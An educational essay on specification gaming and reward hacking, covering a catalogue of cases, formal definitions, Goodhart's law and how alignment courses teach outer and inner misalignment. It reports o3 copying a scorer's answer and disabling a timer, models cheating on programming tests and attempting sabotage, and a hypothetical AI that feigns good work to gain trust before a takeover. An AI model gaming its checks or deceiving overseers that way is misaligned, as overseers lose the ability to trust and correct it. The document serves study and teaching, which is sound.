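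The number of entries depends partly on what counts as one case. For example, three faults in learned rewards for Atari games have separate entries, although all three come from a single 2018 paper, while the four physics exploits from hide-and-seek share one entry.

People are also more likely to submit striking stories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 projects produce specification gaming, and that 100 of those cases are funny and 400 are dull. If people submit half of the funny cases and 5 percent of the dull ones, the list gets 50 funny cases and 20 dull ones. Funny cases then make up 71 percent of the list but only 20 percent of all cases. If the same 500 cases had come from 100,000 projects, the rate of gaming would be 0.5 percent instead of 5, but the list would be the same because nobody submits projects in which nothing went wrong.

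### Why a catalogue can do without a rate

None of this matters if the catalogue is meant to show that a failure is possible, because one sound case is enough for that. Showing that the failure recurs takes several independent cases, and the list has about 50 after merging entries that share a source or a system. They date from the early 1980s to 2021 and include evolved circuits, game players, robots and a text generator. The conclusion that the failure recurs would hold unless a great many entries were false or garbled.

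Palisade Research, which studies how AI models behave, explains in *Help keep AI under human control* that existence proofs like these show that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions, but reveal less about when and why it does.

Krakovna argues that closing loopholes one by one does not scale. Projects in which fixing one exploit led to another are better evidence for this than a long list of exploits from unrelated projects, since each of those projects may have had only one loophole, which its designers then closed for good. The StarCraft II agents learned to leave the controlled area after the researchers stopped them from farming shields, and Krcah's simulated jumpers found a second exploit when he changed how he measured a jump. A spreadsheet with one line for each exploit makes such sequences hard to see.

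## What the cases share

An evolved circuit, a racing boat and a language model that writes code are very different systems, but the stories about them follow much the same four steps:

1. The designer picks something measurable that goes along with the intended goal, at least for the kinds of behaviour the designer has in mind.
2. The search comes across a different kind of behaviour, whether it works by evolution, training or a model's own reasoning.
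3. Nothing in the score penalizes that behaviour for missing the goal.
4. The score looks like success until someone examines the behaviour itself.

| Case | Stand-in, and the behaviour it suits | Behaviour found | What the score ignores | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio | Steady 25 kHz output, from a circuit that generates it | Amplifying signals from PCs | Where the signal comes from | An oscilloscope |
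| CoastRunners | Points, for a boat that follows the course | Circling in a lagoon | Finishing the race | Watching the boat |
| Lego brick | Height of the bottom face, for an arm that lifts | Turning the brick over | Whether the arm holds the brick | Watching the arm |
| Grasping hand | Approval from one camera angle, for a hand that touches things | Hovering in front of the object | Depth | A closer look at the scene |
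| Box surfing | Seeing hiders, for agents that move as people do | Riding on a box | Whether real physics allows it | Watching the games |
| o3 speeding up code | Measured time, for a program that does the work | Copying the scorer's answer | How the program got the answer | Reading the code |
| Keys and Chests | None: the reward was for the intended goal | Fetching useless keys in new mazes | Nothing: the detours cost reward | The agent's route |

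The grasping hand fits the last step only loosely, because people were watching all along, but from an angle that hid the gap between the hand and the object. Sometimes unusually good scores are a warning sign. Feldt's aircraft brake reached near-perfect scores suspiciously early, and the program that deleted its target files suddenly produced many perfect scores.

Keys and Chests differs from the pattern at the start, because its reward matched the intended goal. The training mazes left that goal ambiguous, so changing the mazes might have helped where a better reward function would not.

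Recent language-model cases show that a missing penalty can have a large effect. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose training score rewarded surface features of an answer and did not penalize refusing to commit to an answer. The paper proves that never committing is the best policy under any such score. The trained model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, and its score rose without any gain in correctness.

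Adding the missing penalty can expose a conflict between goals. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a research agent had to build a hierarchy of clusters and raised its coherence score by creating many single-item clusters. The team limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. In 15 runs, the agent never met all three targets at once, and the team concluded that the targets were in tension.

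### A definition, and three ways to steer a boat

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem, with the boat and the evolved radio among their opening examples. Let $J_{\text{int}}(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under the intended reward function, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ the total under the proxy. The two functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

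$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{int}}(\pi') < J_{\text{int}}(\pi)$$

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended reward. If no change does this, the functions are unhackable.

Three policies in the invented boat race from earlier serve as an example. Suppose the intended reward is 100 for finishing in 100 seconds, 1 less for each additional second, and 0 for not finishing.

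| Policy | Proxy reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 157 | 100 |
| Circle | 284 | 0 |

Changing from Drift to Race raises both rewards. Changing from Drift to Circle raises the proxy and leaves the intended reward at 0, which the definition allows. Changing from Race to Circle raises the proxy by 127 and lowers the intended reward by 100, so the functions are hackable. If the boat could only drift or race, the same two functions would be unhackable, because more points would always mean better racing. Hackability therefore depends on the available policies as well as the rewards.

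### Why the set of policies matters

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers large sets of policies, those containing at least one policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly in any direction without taking it out of the set (formally, sets that contain an open set). They prove that two reward functions can be unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility.

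The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that the agent can reach every state. The reward, averaged over what happens next, must depend only on the current state and action. The theorem assumes nothing else about how the environment works.

The reason is geometric. If $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, its value is

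$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

Total reward is linear in the visit counts $F^\pi$. When the counts can shift in every direction and the two reward functions point in different directions, some small shift raises one total and lowers the other. In the race, a boat that circles the lagoon once before setting off earns 169 points but finishes 10 seconds late, so its intended reward is 90. This slight variation on Race is enough to make the proxy hackable, even without Circle.

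Designers cannot avoid hackable proxies by considering only policies close to the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still contain open sets. With a finite set of policies, however, useful unhackable proxies exist. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1 point each, and a proxy that omits the kitchen. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, a gain on the proxy never means a loss in true reward, because cleaning one more of the other two rooms makes up for leaving the kitchen. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to tossing the coin and skipping the other rooms then raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

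*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the result for finite sets. The result fails if all the visit counts lie on one line. For example, with only two policies, any two rewards that distinguish between them rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders.

A hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking, because the definition requires only that a bad change of policy exists, not that training would make it. The definition also counts harmless disagreements, such as a dishwashing robot's failure to discover that solving climate change would be better. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimization, and checking any policy trained on a learned reward before using it. The overseer that blocked deaths in Road Runner was an attempt to limit the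 available policies.

### A more forgiving definition

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, objected that almost no real proxy could pass this test. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Rewarding the opposite of the goal would end badly, but it isn't hacking under this definition because that reward was never a reasonable proxy. If the base policy for the boat is a person who finishes in 130 seconds, earning an intended reward of 70, the circling boat is hacking but the boat with the detour is not.

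The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation, $\Delta$ the improvement over the base policy in standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ a measure of how far the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 1 and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If $\chi^2$ increases to 9 and the other values stay the same, the lower limit falls to −1, so the policy may be worse than the one it replaced. Even when the correlation is strong, a policy that moves far enough from familiar behaviour is no longer guaranteed to improve the true reward.

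Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty for straying from a base policy in five environments. In a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57,380, while training with the best penalty raised it to −1,150, close to the −930 from training on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repairs the reward function instead and proves that the repaired rewards are not hackable in Laidlaw's sense. Both approaches need a sensible base policy, which Layzell did not have when he started from randomly wired transistors.

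### What the definitions leave out

Skalse's definition compares two rewards in one environment, so it does not cover box surfing, where the reward was reasonable but the simulator's physics was wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* keeps the reward fixed and compares two sets of rules for how the world responds. The rules are exploitable if one policy beats another under the first set but loses to it under the second, as box surfing does in the simulator and in reality. By nearly the same theorem as Skalse's, two sets of rules are exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set, unless they rank the policies identically or one ranks them all equal. Unlike in Skalse's case, restricting the policies to a finite set does not guarantee a way to avoid exploitability.

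The paper does offer a safe planning horizon. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the two sets of rules differ by at most $\delta$ in their probabilities for the next state, no two policies can swap places by more than $\varepsilon$ under both sets as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$$

For $\delta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this allows about 10 steps. But $\delta$ is the largest difference in any situation, and a seeker pushing forward on top of a box moves in the simulator but would stay put in reality. That makes $\delta$ equal to 1, so even the paper's exact formula guarantees little more than a single step.

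Keys and Chests falls outside Skalse's definition because the proxy and the intended reward are the same function, so they cannot rank policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests treating such cases as the exploitation of a training environment that is an imperfect model of the real one. The corridor example nearly fits this account, but exploitation requires the ranking of two policies to reverse between the two environments, and the key collector and the chest opener tied in training.

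All these definitions also assume a true reward that ranks every possible policy, which designers rarely have. Krakovna and colleagues note that faulty assumptions are often details that "simply never occurred to the designer". In the maze experiment with the yellow gem and the red line, nobody had decided whether colour or shape mattered. Even researchers who use the same simulator can disagree about which reward is the true one. Pan and colleagues treated the cost of insulin treatment as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse, so a policy that counts as hacking in one study could count as an improvement in the other.

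Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, treat the true reward as uncertain until the designer has had time to work it out. They still assume that with enough time the designer could write it down, but for the gem and the line there may have been no true reward to write down. Their main concern is how bad an outcome is, which they judge by comparing an agent's performance with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Anything below that baseline is harmful. By this standard the circling boat did no harm, since without it there would have been no race. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm but not a catastrophic amount, so they add a second, usually much lower reference point, the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences. The closer an agent brings the world to that point, the more it has undone of what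 people have built.

### Goodhart's law

Economists knew about this problem long before AI researchers did. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Skalse and colleagues give the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

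*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, the measure is the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. If goal and error are independent, average zero and vary equally, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected goal value of only 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players by height alone. Any inexact measure has this defect, but the result is usually disappointing rather than perverse, because higher scores still mean better candidates on average.

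That reassurance depends on large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it holds for normally distributed errors. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values of the goal, the very highest scores accompany worse results. The Q\*bert glitch suggests how this could happen, since a bug that yields nearly a million points can outscore normal play.

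The extremal variant fits the boat best. In this variant, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Points track progress for boats that follow the course, but not for boats in the lagoon. *Embedded Agency* describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional error because the behaviour changes abruptly.

In the causal variant, someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by altering them. The Lego arm did something similar when it raised the brick's bottom face without lifting the brick. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a language-model example. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned reward may be higher for longer answers, and training then makes answers longer but no better.

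The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty in colonial India that led people to breed cobras and collect the reward for killing them. The StarCraft II agents that farmed enemy shields were, in effect, doing the same thing. Whether a trained policy is really a second party, or just part of the designer's own search, is debatable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserved the adversarial variant for policies that actively manipulate the proxy and considered its own models too weak to do so. A better candidate is o3, which disabled part of the timer that measured its work.

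### Do more capable systems game more?

Teachers often conclude that specification gaming gets worse as systems improve, and some evidence supports this. Larger networks exploited several of Pan and colleagues' faulty rewards that smaller ones had not, and language models gamed more after reasoning training. The NetHack agent had to survive for a long time before it could discover its hallucination trick by chance.

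The most general argument is theoretical. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and picks the best policy for a fixed reward based only on outcomes. They give conditions under which the result is catastrophic unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In this model, a robot with an untrained network is safe because it falls over, while a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world. They prove that limiting capability to the right level between these extremes yields valuable outcomes, so performance first improves with capability and then collapses.

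That proof applies to an optimizer whose objective nobody revises. Marklund and colleagues themselves observe that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective. The danger also depends on the shape of the error. If the proxy total $\hat J$ is never off by more than $c$ for any policy, then the policy $\hat\pi$ that is best on the proxy and the truly best policy $\pi^*$ satisfy

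$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\hat\pi) - c \ge \hat J(\pi^*) - c \ge J(\pi^*) - 2c$$

The loss is then at most $2c$, however capable the system is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against confusing such a bound with an error that only looks small on tested examples, because optimization may lead to policies where the error is much larger, as it did in the lagoon.

Greater skill can also end an exploit when the agent has settled early on a policy that scores below the best available one, as in Road Runner. The agent that cut down its forest also learned, with further training, to leave some trees standing. In CoastRunners, greater skill would not end the exploit, because the exploit was the best available policy under the score.

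Language models complicate the lesson further, since they can understand what a user wants. Understanding alone did not stop o3 from hacking, but in Gomez's experiment a written policy and a reporting tool greatly reduced hacking by the same models. Reward design may also matter. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report that hacking rates varied with how often agents received reward and how well the reward matched the true objective. This finding needs independent confirmation, because 13,091 of the 15,247 episodes were labelled by their own detectors rather than by people.

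Better evaluation helps only while it remains reliable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes agents that neglect whatever a fixed evaluation doesn't measure from agents that make their work harder to evaluate. It conjectures that sufficiently capable agents will move from the first kind of gaming to the second. But the simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera had already made its work harder to evaluate, even though it was not a capable system.

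## How courses use the cases to teach outer and inner misalignment

Introductory courses on AI alignment teach outer and inner misalignment mainly through cases, with little mathematics. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* (2022, now archived) set out an eight-week course for people from many backgrounds and let those new to reinforcement learning skip the formal definitions. Participants prepared for about two hours a week, then met in groups of four to six to discuss the readings and one exercise.

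### Ngo's exercise, with a model answer

In week 2, participants read the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues and then the experiments by Langosco and colleagues. Ngo uses the article for outer misalignment and the experiments for inner misalignment. In the first exercise, participants explain why it would be wrong to describe the agents in the article as displaying goal misgeneralization, then propose a toy experiment that could demonstrate goal misgeneralization. Ngo links to answers for the introductory week on machine learning but not for week 2, so the answer below is only a suggestion.

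The agents in the article earned high reward for unwanted behaviour. The boat collected more points by circling, and the robot arm earned its grasping reward by turning the brick over. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right, but in a new situation the system pursues a different goal that had done just as well in training. The agents in the article misbehaved in their training environment, so there was no new situation in which two goals could lead to different behaviour.

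This is a judgement about the evidence, not about everything the agents learned. In a note for the same week, Ngo points out that a policy does not refer to the reward function while it carries out a task. Nobody knows whether the boat had learned to seek points or just to circle in that lagoon. If OpenAI had moved the targets and the boat had kept circling in empty water, that would have shown that it had learned the wrong goal, in addition to the reward being faulty.

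The toy experiment needs a correct reward and a misleading coincidence in training. Suppose a simulated robot carries parcels along a corridor with four numbered doors. It earns 1 point for leaving a parcel at the door whose number is on the label. A lamp always shines over the correct door in training, but over a wrong one in the test.

| What the robot has learned | Correct deliveries, lamp over a wrong door | Correct deliveries, lamp over a random door |
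|---|---|---|
| To match the numbers | 100% | 100% |
| To go to the lamp | 0% | 25% |
| Nothing useful, so it picks a door at random | 25% | 25% |

Putting the lamp over a wrong door gives the clearest result, because a robot that follows the lamp then does worse than one that guesses. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in their sphere experiment, where the agent that followed the wrong bot scored far below a random policy. If the lamp shone over a random door, a robot that followed it would score about the same as one that had learned nothing.

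Teachers can mark such answers against the requirements Shah and colleagues set for their own examples. The system must do well in training and badly in the new situation before any retraining, and it must visibly keep its skills. It must also score almost as well as possible on some non-trivial task. A robot that carries every parcel straight to the lamp meets all of these requirements.

The student should also show that the robot could have achieved the intended goal. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it can learn the task quickly compared with a model that starts from scratch. The student could therefore briefly retrain the robot with the lamp in random places and compare its progress with that of an untrained robot. To find out whether the lamp caused the failure, the student could train another robot with the lamp in random places from the beginning.

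In another exercise for the week, Ngo asks what a wrongly learned goal would look like in a language model such as GPT-3, and how to test for it. The Gopher example, in which the model output a question about what 6 was, answers both parts. The prompt instructed the model to give an expression's value once it had the values of all the variables, and testing it on an expression with no unknowns was enough to expose the problem.

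### Where later courses put the two failures

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, once taught outer and inner misalignment in separate units. Unit 2 covered reward misspecification, using the article by Krakovna and colleagues and OpenAI's post about the grasping hand. Unit 3 covered goal misgeneralization and included the paper by Langosco and colleagues.

BlueDot Impact's current course groups the technical problems in *Unit 1*, which takes just under two hours and includes a video on specification gaming and METR's report on o3. No title in the unit includes the term "goal misgeneralization", but the readings include an essay by Ajeya Cotra that Ngo's curriculum recommends for tying the week's ideas together. The video's narrator presents specification gaming, reward hacking, outer misalignment and Goodhart's law as names for the same general phenomenon. To understand what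 "outer" means, students who start with this unit will need a case in which the reward is correct but the system still learns the wrong goal.

MIT AI Alignment runs a fellowship that spends a week on each kind of misalignment. In *Week 2*, on outer misalignment, fellows read the article by Krakovna and colleagues and three pieces on language models. In *Week 3*, on inner misalignment, they watch a video on mesa-optimizers and read about three studies of language models. The papers with the Keys and Chests and monster grid experiments are only further reading, so fellows can finish the week without reading about a controlled experiment on a simple agent.

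Anthropic's paper on reward hacking is recommended reading in the outer week, and its blog post about the same study is core reading in the inner week. The cheating on programming tests belongs in the outer week because training rewarded it. The attempted sabotage, which had not been rewarded, bears on one of the inner week's objectives, evaluating evidence that narrow reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment.

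But MIT introduces its week on inner misalignment as covering goals that differ from the training objective "even when that objective is correct", and the objective in Anthropic's study was not correct. Students will find the double listing less confusing if they classify each behaviour separately instead of the whole study. The cheating is clearly specification gaming, but researchers disagree about how to classify the sabotage.

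A university-style reading list, *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), keeps Ngo's order but replaces the paper by Langosco and colleagues with the one by Shah and colleagues.

| Course | Readings on specification gaming | Readings on wrongly learned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Week 2: Krakovna and colleagues | Week 2: Langosco and colleagues |
| BlueDot Impact, earlier course | Unit 2: Krakovna and colleagues | Unit 3: Langosco and colleagues |
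| BlueDot Impact, current course | Unit 1: video and METR's report | None named as such in unit 1 |
| *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* | Week 1: Krakovna and colleagues | Week 2: Shah and colleagues |
| MIT | Week 2: Krakovna and colleagues | Week 3: mostly language models; simple agents optional |

### Google DeepMind's table and quiz

Google DeepMind offers a much shorter introduction. *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* lists 75 minutes of recorded talks and exercises, including a ten-minute talk on where misaligned goals come from and a three-minute classification quiz. In the workbook for the course, Shah and Krakovna reduce the classification to two yes-or-no questions:

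| Kind of failure | Incorrect training data? | Acting competently towards a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | No | Yes |
| Capability misgeneralization | No | No |

Shah and colleagues count the rewards that a reinforcement learning agent receives as part of its training data, so the data are incorrect if training rewarded behaviour that nobody wanted. A system counts as competent if it pursues any goal competently, including one that the designers would reject. The table has no row for a system with incorrect data and no competence.

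The quiz describes four failures and offers the three categories plus "it depends", which means there is not enough information. The workbook contains no answers, so the answers below come from applying the table to what is known about each case.

The answer to the Q\*bert item is specification gaming. In it, an agent baited an enemy for extra lives instead of changing the colour of the cubes. The game's score rewarded the baiting, so the training data were incorrect. The agent was also competent, since the trick depended on good timing.

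The InstructGPT item is much like the grocery-store case, except that the model explains how to break into a neighbour's house. The model is clearly competent at giving information, so the classification depends on whether the training data were incorrect. The model has misgeneralized if raters would have preferred a polite refusal, and it is gaming the specification if they would have preferred the instructions.

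The preference formula from the grasping-hand case makes this more exact. Let $q$ be the share of raters who would prefer the instructions to a refusal. A reward predictor that matched their choices would give the instructions an advantage of

$$R_{\text{instructions}} - R_{\text{refusal}} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $q = 0.8$ the instructions score about 1.4 points higher, and with $q = 0.2$ about 1.4 points lower. In a private communication to Shah and colleagues, one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters were divided on such answers. If $q$ was close to a half, the reward hardly favoured either answer, and neither category fits well. "It depends" is therefore the right choice.

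In the third item, GPT-3 fails to repeat a strange token. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of one, that a language model handles as a single item. This failure is capability misgeneralization, because nothing suggests that the training data rewarded wrong repetitions and the reply does not serve any obvious goal. Langosco and colleagues use a more visual example in their slides, where the CoinRun agent cannot cope when the contrast of the picture changes. The answer for GPT-3 would be different if its replies followed a pattern, such as always returning a synonym, because it would then be competently doing a task that nobody had set.

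The last quiz item is the Lego brick. The reward was incorrect because the agent could earn it by flipping the brick. The agent was also good at obtaining that reward, so this is specification gaming. Krakovna, who wrote the quiz, includes the case in her list of specification gaming examples, so her answer is presumably the same.

According to these answers, none of the four items is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, and a student who answered "specification gaming" every time would get half right. Teachers who use the quiz should add at least one item with a correct reward, such as Keys and Chests or CoinRun.

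### When "it depends" is the right answer

"It depends" is the right answer when a missing fact would decide one of the questions. A good answer identifies that fact and explains what would follow either way, as with the raters' preferences for InstructGPT.

The missing fact can also be the intended goal, as in the choice between the yellow gem and the red line. In the case of the agent that cut down its forest, it is unclear whether the agent was competent enough to pursue the intended goal.

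Students sometimes need persuading that not every gap in the evidence matters. Nobody knows how many training runs produced an arm that flipped the brick. That number would be strong evidence of how common the behaviour is, but it would not change the classification.

### CoastRunners and Keys and Chests side by side

The boat and the key collector make a good pair because both agents skilfully collect something that is not what the designers wanted.

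| | CoastRunners | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Finish the race | Open chests |
| What earned reward | Points for hitting targets | Each chest opened |
| Where the unwanted behaviour appeared | In the game it trained on | In mazes with more keys than chests |
| Incorrect training data? | Yes | No |
| Acting competently towards a goal? | Yes, it timed its circles to hit the targets | Mostly, it found its way to the keys |
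| Effect of the behaviour on reward | Raised it | Wasted time and could lower it |
| Classification | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralization |

The agent sometimes chased the on-screen display of keys it was already carrying, which looks more like a failure of capability.

Changing one fact in each case reverses its classification. If Langosco and colleagues had rewarded the agent for every key, fetching useless keys would have earned reward, and the same route through the maze would be specification gaming. Now imagine that OpenAI had trained the boat with a reward only for finishing, on courses where the targets marked the way to the finish. If the boat then circled for targets in a new lagoon, it would look the same on video as the original boat but earn no reward, and this would be goal misgeneralization.

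### A lesson that starts without the label

A teacher could build a session of about 45 minutes around this pair. The steps are the same for each case:

1. Describe the case without its label and without words such as "hack", "cheat" and "trick".
2. Ask each student to write down the intended goal, what earned reward, and whether the behaviour appeared in training or in a new situation.
3. Ask whether the unwanted behaviour earned a high reward, and only then introduce DeepMind's two questions.
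4. Ask for one change that would repair the system, and for a prediction of what the agent would do afterwards.
5. Change one fact in the story and ask for a new classification.

For Keys and Chests, the description could be as short as "Researchers trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where it collected keys it could not use." This leaves out what the agent was rewarded for, so students have to ask, and by asking they learn which facts the classification depends on.

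Some university teaching uses similar distinctions. In *Agent Safety, Security, and Society*, Ammanabrolu separates the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the reward function) and the revealed specification (how the system behaves after optimizing that reward). Ammanabrolu also asks whose values the designer represents. That question is absent from most of the cases, but it would suit the insulin simulation, where patients might disagree about the goal.

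Asking for a repair reveals the most about a student's understanding, because a working repair is harder to guess than the right label. For Keys and Chests, a student who suggests no longer rewarding keys has misunderstood the case, since keys were never rewarded. Multiplying the reward for each chest by ten would not help either. In the training corridor from the earlier example, the key collector and the chest opener open their chests at the same steps, so they get equal totals whatever the reward per chest. Adding mazes with surplus keys to the training set would favor the chest opener.

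The boat problem can be solved by adding a bonus for finishing that is large enough to make finishing the better plan. Some students will want to remove a target instead, but in the invented race from earlier, circling was still the better plan with only two targets. Training on more courses would not solve the problem either if the new courses also had places where circling scored higher than finishing.

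Some repairs stop a behaviour without addressing its cause. For example, a designer can stop the boat by changing the lagoon instead of the points. Students should therefore explain why the behaviour occurred before they propose a repair.

Videos help, particularly with the simple games, but they can make a behaviour look more consistent than it was. Shah and colleagues call their CoinRun videos "cherry-picked" on their paper's website. Teachers who show a video should also give the measured results.

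### Mistakes to expect

Nobody seems to have published a count of the mistakes students make with these cases, but one predictable mistake is to call every surprising behaviour inner misalignment. The baiting agent in Q\*bert was surprising, but it earned points for what it did. The classification depends on what training rewarded, whether or not the designers expected the behaviour.

A failure after training isn't necessarily inner misalignment, though a student may also assume it is. For example, o3's training might have rewarded exploits like the one it used on METR's scorer, in which case its training data were incorrect and the failure would be outer misalignment. Students can't check this without access to OpenAI's training runs, so the better answer is that the classification depends on what the training rewarded.

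Students who are used to video games may confuse the proxy reward with the intended goal and object that the boat did nothing wrong, because the aim of a game is to get points. Asking what OpenAI would have said the goal was before it saw the boat in the lagoon usually helps them separate the two. The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of skill as a wrong goal. An agent that never reaches the coin because it bumps into walls is not pursuing a different goal.

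The hardest habit to break may be crediting a simple agent with intent. OpenAI said that the simulated hand tricked the people judging it, and *Reward Hacking*, Hasegawa-Johnson's lecture for an AI course at the University of Illinois, has a part called "AI that lies and cheats". Such words may suit a language model that can state what the user wanted, but they suggest too much intent in a simulated hand that had learned where to hover.

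One remedy is to have students rewrite the sentence with training as the cause: people approved of clips in which the hand hovered in front of the object, so training made hovering more likely. A useful discussion question from Ngo is when it helps to describe a chess program as having the goal of winning.

### No evidence yet that the exercises work

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these exercises improves students' understanding. The syllabuses and the workbook report no test results. That a case is on many reading lists shows only that teachers find it useful.

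Remembering a case also doesn't mean a student can classify a new one. In the study notes *Ngo et al. The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2023)*, Matuschak asks for an empirical example of goal misgeneralization and gives Keys and Chests as the answer. A student could memorize that answer and still misclassify CoinRun.

A fair test would randomly assign students either to do the classification exercise or to spend the same time reading about the cases. A week later, both groups would classify cases they had not seen, and someone who did not know which group each student was in would mark their explanations. Suppose half of the readers classified a new case correctly, and the exercise raised this to 65 percent. If each student classified one case, the study would need about 170 students in each group, or about 34 of Ngo's discussion groups, to have an 80 percent chance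 of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would need fewer students if each classified several cases.

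## Disputes over the outer and inner division

Students need clear categories to sort cases reliably, but alignment researchers disagree about whether the division between outer and inner misalignment is clear. Critics of the division include people who helped establish the terms and people whose experiments illustrate them.

### Why two problems might be better than one

The division is useful mainly because the two failures need different repairs. OpenAI could have stopped the boat from circling by changing the scoring. In Keys and Chests, the scoring was already right, and the agent needed to train in mazes with more keys than chests.

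Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that the inner alignment problem can remain after the outer one is solved. A perfect reward ensures that the intended policy is among those that score highest in training, but other policies may score just as high.

The most worrying alternative to a well-intentioned policy is one that behaves well in order to get through training. Ngo argues in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) that systems with many different wrong goals could plausibly earn as much reward as a well-intentioned one by acting deceptively. Rewarding good behaviour more accurately would not expose these systems, which is a strong reason to give this problem its own name.

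### Shah's quiz for researchers

Rohin Shah, the first author of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, thinks the labels work badly for classifying failures. His *Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused* (2023) describes a quiz he gave to more than ten full-time alignment researchers.

In the first scenario, an AI writes changes to a program and earns reward when human programmers accept them. During training, the programmers always judge the changes correctly. After deployment, the AI forces people to spend all day accepting useless changes. In the second scenario, the same things happen, but the AI had planned this all along and wrote useful code in training only to win the programmers' trust.

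Most of the researchers called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost all called the second inner misalignment. But the second scenario is the first with more information added. Given only the first description, there is some probability that the AI was already planning its takeover. Anyone who counts such planning as inner misalignment must give the first scenario at least that probability of being inner misalignment. If the probability is 40 percent, "outer" has at most a 60 percent chance of being right. The majority's answers are consistent only if those researchers thought such planning unlikely, and Shah doubts that they did.

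The survey was small and informal, and Shah reports that people changed their minds quickly after discussing it. He is much less confident that researchers remain confused when they have time to think. He suggests that people may say "outer" when a story describes the training process and "inner" when it describes the system's reasoning, although most failures involve both. A teacher who says that the boat "wanted" points could therefore lead students to the wrong label.

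### Was the reward in Keys and Chests correct?

Shah's second objection is that the classification depends on rewards that nobody ever gave. The training records are consistent with a reward that measures how useful the programmers judge a change to be, and also with one that measures the probability that they click "accept". The forced approvals would score low under the first reward, making the failure inner, but high under the second, making it outer.

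Shah thinks simple cases such as CoinRun avoid this problem, because a program calculates the reward and people agree on what it would have given elsewhere. Even there, though, the label depends on lines of code that training never used. Imagine two reward functions for Keys and Chests:

- $R$ gives 1 point for each chest opened.
- $R'$ does the same in mazes with at least as many chests as keys, but gives 1 point for each key in all other mazes.

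Every training maze had twice as many chests as keys, so the two functions would have given exactly the same rewards. With the same random numbers, training would have produced the same parameters:

$$R = R' \text{ throughout training} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_R = \theta_{R'}$$

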